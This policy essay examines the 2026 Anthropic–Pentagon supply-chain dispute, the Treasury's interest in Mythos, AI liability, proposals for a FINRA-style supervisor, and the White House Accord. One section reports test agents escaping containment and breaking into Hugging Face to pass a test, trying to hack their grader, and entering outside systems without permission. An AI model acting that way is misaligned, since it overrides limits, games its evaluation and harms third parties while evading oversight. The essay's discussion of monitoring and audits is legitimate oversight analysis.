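Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that made boots for the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the ban.

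The department's written case was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations and could change how its models behaved. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the department he had no objection to that use of Claude.

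Michael's emails weaken his memo. On 4 March, two days after he had called Anthropic a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. If he feared that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models, a signed contract should not have reassured him much, though he may have thought it would remove the danger.

### Two laws and two rulings

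Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The other, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, also covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to stop it from working.

In San Francisco, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She read the 2010 law as being about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The government's explanation had also changed. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A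 week later he mentioned only the risk from future versions, which the department could test before using.

On 8 April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in the military's purchase of AI during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one.

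Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not change this, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

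Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean deliberate deception, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading makes more sense of the law. Every lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so if training alone counts as manipulation, a defence secretary could bring any lab under the statute. The secretary would still have to find a national security risk, but that limit may not be very strict, because the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining the department's different uses of Claude.

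On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, although three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

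For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including systems that contractors build or run for it. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its business with defence contractors that is unrelated to those systems. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

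Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to employees that later leaked. He had just lost a customer to a competitor, so he may have been biased.

The value of a safety layer depends on who controls it. If OpenAI runs a filter that blocks forbidden requests, it has a stronger safeguard than Anthropic had, because Anthropic relied on a promise from a customer whose prompts it could not read. But OpenAI may also have little more than a promise if the Pentagon can switch the filter off.

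It is less clear what Google agreed to. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so his department was supposed to ask Google for the same "any lawful use" term. In February he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, but he was bargaining at the time, and his remark does not show what Google signed.

Agreeing to "any lawful use" gives the government permission, but the model may still refuse a lawful request unless the lab also agrees to remove the refusal. OpenAI and Google could therefore end up in a dispute like Anthropic's, but over a safeguard instead of a contract clause. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas, who was already worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

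### The Treasury stops, then asks for Mythos

The Treasury had no part in the argument about weapons, but it followed Trump's instruction quickly. On Monday 2 March, Bessent announced on X that his department was "terminating all use of Anthropic products". By the end of the week, its staff could no longer use Claude on the department's systems.

Judge Lin later held that this order was unlawful. The Treasury and other agencies had argued that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping". She accepted that an agency may choose its software, but found that these agencies had dropped Anthropic to carry out a presidential punishment. Her temporary ruling in March had already removed the main legal obstacle to using Anthropic's products again.

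The Treasury soon wanted to use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, to search for vulnerabilities. Sam Corcos, the department's chief information officer, discussed the model with his cybersecurity team and told staff to prepare for threats from powerful AI. He hoped the team would have the model within days, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, which relayed a Bloomberg report of 14 April. Neither of Anthropic's bans would have affected this work.

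Three days later, Bessent joined White House chief of staff Susie Wiles in her meeting with Amodei. They discussed the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's security practices, Axios reported. Both sides had tried beforehand to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, and sources expected the next steps to involve departments other than the Pentagon. A source familiar with Bessent's thinking told Axios that he accepted that Anthropic was a private company but also saw "a role for government".

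That position is much softer than his announcement in March, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because a model that might refuse an order in combat can still be very good at finding flaws in payment software. Michael's broader claim, that a hostile Anthropic might hide something in its models, is harder to reconcile with the Treasury's request, because a hidden defect would be just as alarming in a system that handles the government's money.

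It is not publicly known whether the Treasury got Mythos. That month the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed officials at several departments, including the Treasury, with the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that the government wanted suitable safeguards in place "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", the Miami Herald reported. But an official then said the work was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

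Senator Elizabeth Warren's 3 June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee, mentions only that he had requested access. Anthropic gave the model to some government partners and told the court that it had committed substantial resources at no cost to national security customers. The Treasury might have received similar terms, but no public agreement confirms this. The Treasury-led clearinghouse was also due to use Mythos, so the department may have benefited from the model without running it itself.

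Other agencies did get Mythos. The National Security Agency was using it by 19 April, Axios reported, even though the agency belongs to the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk. Senator Mark Warner said in June, citing the agency's director, that the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An official separately confirmed that the model had found flaws in classified systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Results like these help explain why civilian departments wanted the model despite the dispute.

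### The government's argument

Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Put more calmly, the government's argument has three premises:

1. Elected officials and the people they appoint, acting within the law, should decide how the government uses force and gathers intelligence.
2. A company has no public mandate for such decisions, and voters cannot remove its executives.
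3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of the decision away from officials.

It follows that a contract should allow every lawful use.

Few people would dispute the first two premises, at least in a democracy. The third is open to objection, because a supplier that declines to help the government do something does not prevent the government from doing it. The Pentagon can buy another model or build its own, and Hegseth said he had plenty of vendors. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to a competitor.

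The government's best reply is that replacing a model can be slow once other systems depend on it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. If the best labs all refused the same use, there might be no good replacement. According to Axios, the Pentagon also considers Anthropic's categories vague. A commander who cannot tell whether an operation counts as "mass surveillance" may have to ask the company, which would then influence the decision.

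Michael said this had nearly become the arrangement. In his account, Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the bans. If so, it was a bad idea, because an executive on the phone could not know enough about the operation to judge it well, and people could die because of the delay. But the sensible remedies are clearer definitions, exceptions settled in advance and a second supplier, none of which requires the government to punish a company for saying no.

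### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case also has three premises:

1. The lab that trained a model knows a good deal about where it fails.
2. A supplier may decline to provide a product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong.
3. The law can permit a use only because it was written before that use was practical.

So a lab may sometimes refuse a use that is lawful.

The surveillance ban shows why the third premise matters. Suppose an agency lawfully holds a hundred million records of where people have travelled and what they have bought. If an analyst needs ten minutes to study one record, a thousand analysts working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to study them all, so the agency has to choose whom to investigate. A model running in thousands of copies could study everyone without any official having to break a law written for human analysts.

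The best objection is that Congress should fill this gap, and that Amodei has no better claim to do so than any other citizen. Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail qualifies it to judge whether Claude can fly a drone safely, but not how much surveillance Americans should accept. If every supplier applied its own ethics, the government's powers would depend partly on which companies happened to be ahead in AI.

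Anthropic can reply that its refusal binds only Anthropic. Congress can still authorise the surveillance and fund another way of doing it, but people cannot easily take back information that an agency has already collected about them. The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the bans would limit the Pentagon very little, though the two sides would still have to agree on what the bans cover.

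Anthropic has the stronger case on refusal. The government is entitled to insist on its terms and buy from another company if Anthropic won't accept them, and Judge Lin left it free to do so. The argument from democracy does not justify also trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers. Anthropic's position would be weaker if it were the only possible supplier, or if it changed its rules after the government had come to depend on its model.

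### When the lab refuses during an attack

Suppose an intruder is inside a Treasury bureau's network. Investigators have found an unfamiliar program on a server and want a model to work out what it does, then write an exploit to test how the intruder got in. The model's safeguards block the request. The bureau asks the lab to turn them off, and the lab refuses.

No agency is known to have been in exactly this position. The closest real case is the company that OpenAI's models breached, which used a Chinese model to investigate after American ones refused to help. The November breach at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau suggests the time pressure an agency could face. Raw Story's *'Absolutely terrifying' mindset running Treasury tech laid bare by massive hack* (2026) reports that during the breach, bank staff told the journalist Catherine Rampell they could not file reports of suspicious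 activity.

The government's argument is strong here because the investigation is lawful, the officials are responsible for the network, and a refusal could leave the intruder inside for longer. Yet the contract term Hegseth wanted, "all lawful uses", would not help much by itself. It would allow the bureau to use the model to write the exploit, but the model would keep refusing until someone changed it.

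Most of Anthropic's reasons for its two bans do not apply to this case. Defending a network is not morally doubtful, and the law is not out of date. The lab may still have a good practical reason to refuse, because the intruder might have stolen the investigators' passwords and the lab would then be giving the attacker an unrestricted hacking tool. It also has reason to ask what the bureau plans to do with the exploit. Running it on an isolated copy of the bureau's own server is very different from using it to break into a computer abroad that the intruder may have hijacked from a hospital.

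Refusing outright would therefore be wrong if the lab could offer a safer way to do the work. The lab could run the model on a clean machine outside the compromised network, limit access to named investigators, log their use, and set a time limit. Labs already prepare versions with reduced safeguards for CAISI and vetted security defenders, so the request has technical precedent.

The lab and the agency should settle this before an attack. The CDC's problem took time to fix even though everyone was cooperating, and an intruder could continue an attack while lawyers negotiated the wording. A contract could say who may ask for the unrestricted version, how they prove their identity and how fast the lab must answer. It could also let the agency keep a second company's model ready. If the lab still refused, the investigators could use that model and resolve the contract dispute afterwards.

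## Who answers for a model that does harm

The Pentagon and Anthropic had a contract to argue over, but a hospital that loses its patient records because a lab's model broke into its computers may never have dealt with the lab. The hospital would want to know who has to pay and whether someone should have caught the problem earlier.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm, and courts usually decide on it after the harm. An audit is an independent check of whether a company's safety measures work, and an auditor who finds a problem can usually only report it. Supervision is continuing oversight by a body that can order a company to change and punish it for refusing.

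### Bessent's refusal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 21 September 2026 that the government would not give the labs a liability shield, a rule that stops victims from suing a company or limits how much they can recover. He described labs letting an employee warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to take over the liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him calling this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He also said that the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

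Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did warn that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, and had put the chance at no more than 10%. Evidence of a request for a liability shield is harder to find.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on 12 September calling for slower progress, and other lab leaders soon supported him, as Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported. The plan in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, has three steps:

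1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

None of these steps would protect a lab from lawsuits by the people and organizations its model harms. The second comes closest, because Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He was probably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An antitrust exemption would protect labs that agreed to slow down together, but the hospital could still sue over its records.

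OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for something similar in an interview that Fortune published on 15 September. Pringle quotes him as saying it would be "insane" not to change how labs work and "have governments understand and put guardrails around this technology". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says more than 1,000 lab employees had also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on pacing AI development.

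Bessent may have heard a different request in private. He may also have thought that any government role in safety would protect labs in practice, since a lab could blame the officials who had reviewed its model.

His remark about slowing down is right for one lab acting alone. Anthropic didn't need permission to let outside evaluators in. But a lab that slows down by itself may lose customers to a faster one, and the president has encouraged the race, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That is why Amodei wanted the second step.

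Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A smaller lab would go bankrupt long before it had paid for damage on that scale, and if the harm is extinction, nobody is left to sue. A company has too little financial reason to prevent damage beyond its own value, so Bessent's answer is weakest for the danger he was asked about.

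The administration accepts some liability shields. The Treasury's clearinghouse depends on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. That protection is narrow and encourages useful sharing, but it does not excuse a company for flaws in its own software.

### Would a government review weaken a victim's case?

Suppose the hospital sues the lab for negligence. The hospital has to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The lab answers that federal officials tested the model for 30 days and raised no objection.

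American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. The review might therefore make the hospital's case harder to win, but the jury could still find that the lab should have watched its model more closely.

Federal law can end such a case, and the Supreme Court has ruled both ways on medical products. In 2008 it held that a patient injured by a burst heart catheter could not sue its maker under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a detailed review and Congress had barred states from adding requirements. In 1996 the court had allowed a suit over a pacemaker that went through a much lighter FDA review. In 2009 it let a musician who lost an arm keep her award against a drug maker, although the FDA had approved the drug's label.

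The voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 differ greatly from the review in the catheter case. Congress did not create them, officials deny that they amount to approval, and no statute bars lawsuits over a model the government has tested. Bessent's worry would become realistic if Congress set up a licensing system and overrode state law for licensed models. Congress could prevent that by adding a sentence to the law that preserves victims' claims.

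A review might even help the hospital. If testers had warned the lab that its model attacked outside systems, the lab could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. But the government has not published its findings on any model, and a court might not let the hospital see classified ones. The most plausible way for today's reviews to weaken a victim's case is that the lab could tell the jury a review took place, while the victim might be unable to show what it found.

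The hospital would also find it very hard to sue the officials. The federal government can be sued only where it has consented, and it has not consented to suits over its employees' policy judgements. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the aviation regulator, which had certified a Boeing 707 with a fire hazard in a lavatory. The families of people who died could not sue the United States over the inspection. If responsibility moved from the labs to the government, many victims would have nobody to collect damages from, which is a better argument for Bessent's position than the one he gave.

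Officials can still share the blame, depending on what they did. A tester who misses a flaw after a careful search has not done much wrong, unlike an official who keeps quiet about a known serious danger or presses a lab to release a model early. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it harder for the government to deny responsibility when he wrote that it had helped to "approve" Fable 5. If Fable 5 later did serious harm, Congress would be entitled to ask him what he had approved. The lab would still owe the victim compensation, because it built the model, knew it best and earned the money from it.

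### Harm from models that nobody has released

The clearest cases of harm in 2026 did not involve a product on sale. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of the test system and into Hugging Face. Pringle reports that they broke into its database to pass the test.

Amodei describes a large group of agents that, without being told to, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models for months while they could use what amounted to a shared message board, and the company noticed only after the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intruder several days before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible.

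Amodei accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He runs OpenAI's main competitor, but he did not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, and wrote that every lab should act as if it had happened to them. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without permission, and that Meta had also reported a testing incident.

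Bessent called the Hugging Face incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", and that seems right, because OpenAI chose the test, built the environment and was supposed to be watching. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. In a negligence case, such warnings would help show that the company could have foreseen the danger. A criminal case would be harder, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break in on purpose, and no person at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack.

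On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Bessent about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter. Banks argued that officials can judge most products by testing them before sale, but that an AI model can do damage while it is still inside the company. He called this gap the "undisclosed models loophole", a term from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

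The loophole is real, but Banks slightly overstated his case in the letter. He wrote that both incidents involved unreleased models, yet he then described only one of the three models in the Anthropic incidents as an internal research model.

Banks wanted to know how well labs protect such models from Chinese thieves, and when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially. He also suggested raising the subject with China. His test was whether a policy would be good for America even if China cheated. If so, the United States loses nothing by proposing that both countries adopt it. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, by 4 October. Such briefings are usually private, and it is unclear whether the Treasury gave one.

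#### Why a check before release comes too late

A lab might finish training a model in March, use it internally, and plan to give it to its first outside partners in September. Under the August framework, officials might get the model in August. By then it would have spent about five months writing code, running tests and using the lab's computers without any outsider examining it. If the lab never meant to release the model, as with the one that got into Australia's Medicare portal, the review would never start.

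An earlier review would not be enough either, because much of what went wrong was in the systems around the model. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents found a way out of their test environment and OpenAI failed to notice. Government testers who run the model on their own isolated machines would learn a lot about its hacking skills, but they would not learn whether the lab's containment and monitoring work.

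Labs also make many experimental versions of a model, and officials could not spend 30 days on each. Supervising the places where labs run them would be more practical. An inspector could ask which test systems can reach the internet, who gets alerted when an agent exceeds its limits, and how fast someone can stop it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do roughly this, since their job includes checking the training process as well as finished models. The main drawback is that every extra person with such access could leak or steal a lab's secrets.

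Incident reporting is a simpler step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force took its first action in response to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In mid-October the force's leaders warned labs that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the defence official who had argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, was to build a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

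A reporting rule only covers what a lab notices, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The task force also did not discuss new laws at its first official meeting, so it did not specify in its warning what would happen to a lab that reported late.

### A FINRA for AI

One proposal would give the labs a permanent supervisor without creating an ordinary government regulator. The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

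Suppose a broker trades constantly in a retired customer's account just to earn commissions. FINRA's staff examine the firm, find the pattern and file a complaint. A panel hears the evidence and can fine or suspend the broker, or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates markets, and finally to a federal court.

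FINRA's members fund it, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. The SEC supervises FINRA and reviews its rules, as the Cato Institute explains. FINRA therefore has the three features that, according to Lawfare, voluntary self-regulation lacks: statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Most of the large labs already belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, which has none of the three.

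Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says he proposed the idea in April and that Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version on 14 July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Bessent had helped to develop.

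Under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review models for a standards body that the federal government oversees. Labs would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would work with government laboratories to design tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised his recommendations, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

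#### What would carry over from finance

FINRA's funding model would carry over well to AI, since industry fees could pay for engineers whom a government agency would struggle to hire. Its speed might carry over too, since a private body can change a technical standard faster than a federal agency can write a regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes speed its main argument, although a year earlier the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA on the grounds that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable.

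Supervision of this kind would also fit Bessent's view of liability. A customer cheated by a broker can still claim compensation if the broker is a member of FINRA. A lab could likewise answer both to a supervisor and to the people its models harm.

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, few of which have much influence on its budget or rules. A similar body for frontier labs might have only six large members. Each would supply a big share of the money and expertise, and any two or three could dominate the discussion of a rule that would slow them down. So the board would need a clear majority of outsiders, and a government agency would need to be willing to overrule the body.

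Expulsion would also be a clumsy penalty. When a small brokerage closes, its customers move their accounts, but when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers everywhere lost a product they relied on. A supervisor whose only penalty was expulsion would probably never use it. It would need smaller penalties, such as suspending one model, stopping one kind of test, or imposing a fine large enough to matter to a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

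FINRA also judges conduct that people understand fairly well, such as excessive trading, which shows up in an account's records. Nobody yet has an equally reliable test for whether a model will attack a stranger's computer, so an AI body would have to develop its standards while enforcing them.

Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC would oversee the new body because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to supervise self-regulators. But the SEC regulates securities markets, which takes very different skills from judging whether a model can build a weapon. Congress could give the role to a better-suited agency, and it would probably have to legislate anyway to make membership compulsory for labs.

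The Constitution may also limit what the new body could do. Critics argue that Congress cannot give government power to private regulators unless officials keep control of it. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI supervisor would face the same problem in an emergency, when it would have the most reason to act before the government reviewed its decision. The legally safest design would have the private body identify the danger and a government official issue any order.

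### The Accord

The administration chose a much lighter approach. On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

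The commitments fit on one page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which sets out four layers of control for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as deployment. The company must also make sure its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
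2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer improves on the August framework in one respect, because it applies during training and so covers models like the ones that got into Hugging Face.

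The third layer is weaker than it sounds because the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a lab's only control on a test environment is a weekly check of the logs, the lab would pass as long as the auditor confirmed that someone checks them every week, even though an agent could spend six days inside a hospital's network before anyone noticed. A useful audit would also assess whether the control is good enough.

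The Accord has no penalties, no regulator and no procedure for complaints. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, the former AI czar, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

A promise without penalties can still have some legal effect. If the hospital sued a lab that had publicly promised to hire an auditor and never did, its lawyers would use the promise to argue that the lab itself knew what reasonable care required. Investors might sue a company that had misled them about its controls. But such cases would take years and would depend on someone discovering the broken promise.

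### The steps agreed on 3 December

The Accord had no dates until the companies met the task force on 3 December. The table follows the White House statement as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported it:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
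| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since a journalist can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But a company can meet every date without completing an audit, because there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist. And the companies promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, which would present the findings to people who can overrule the chief executive.

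The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own. If so, six auditors could approve six different levels of safety. The companies did agree in the Accord to meet regularly about common standards, and the government could ask them to publish the first set in January.

The same meeting produced a statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and messages secret. The task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording does not rule out a threat that is narrow or a few years away, so it does not give a bank good reason to put off replacing old encryption. A bank that waited and lost money would be unlikely to recover it from the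 officials or companies that had reassured it.

### Whether voluntary promises hold

The best argument for audited self-regulation is that it can begin now. Labs know their own systems, and an auditor with a contract can see records that a lab would not publish. Lawmakers could later base a law on the controls that work, while a law written today might require the wrong tests. A public audit would also help customers and insurers choose a safer lab, which would give other labs a commercial reason to improve.

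That last benefit depends on the auditor being willing to give bad news to the company that pays it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but nobody has the job of inspecting auditors under the Accord.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks the incentives are wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei was calling for restraint while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective only because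 serious government penalties back them up. This objection is fair, though evaluators without such penalties can still tell the public what they find, but only if the lab's contract lets them.

The labs' record is mixed. They have kept up voluntary testing with the government since 2024, under two administrations. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic promised in September to bring in embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by November. Neither promise was very burdensome, and testing also kept the labs on good terms with officials who could ban their products.

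Other promises changed when they became harder to keep. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its commitment to protect model weights from insiders. Earlier in 2026 it dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases, citing the speed of progress in the field. Announcing the second change was better than quietly breaking the promise, but outsiders who had relied on either commitment could do nothing. It is harder to judge whether 15 companies kept the safety commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023, because no agency had the power to check.

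The important exception is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which shows that a lab can keep a promise at great expense. The company kept its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare although it expected the government's measures to cost it several billion dollars in 2026. But the bans were the chief executive's own policy, and Amodei defended them in public. The Accord's commitments are less interesting to the public, and a lab could weaken them without anyone noticing, for instance by limiting what its auditor examines.

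Amodei does not think promises are enough. In the November essay he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a controlled pace of development. Such a law would favour a company that already does some of these things, so competitors may suspect his motives. It would also expose Anthropic to penalties it does not face today, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's description of labs as trying to hand their responsibility to the government.
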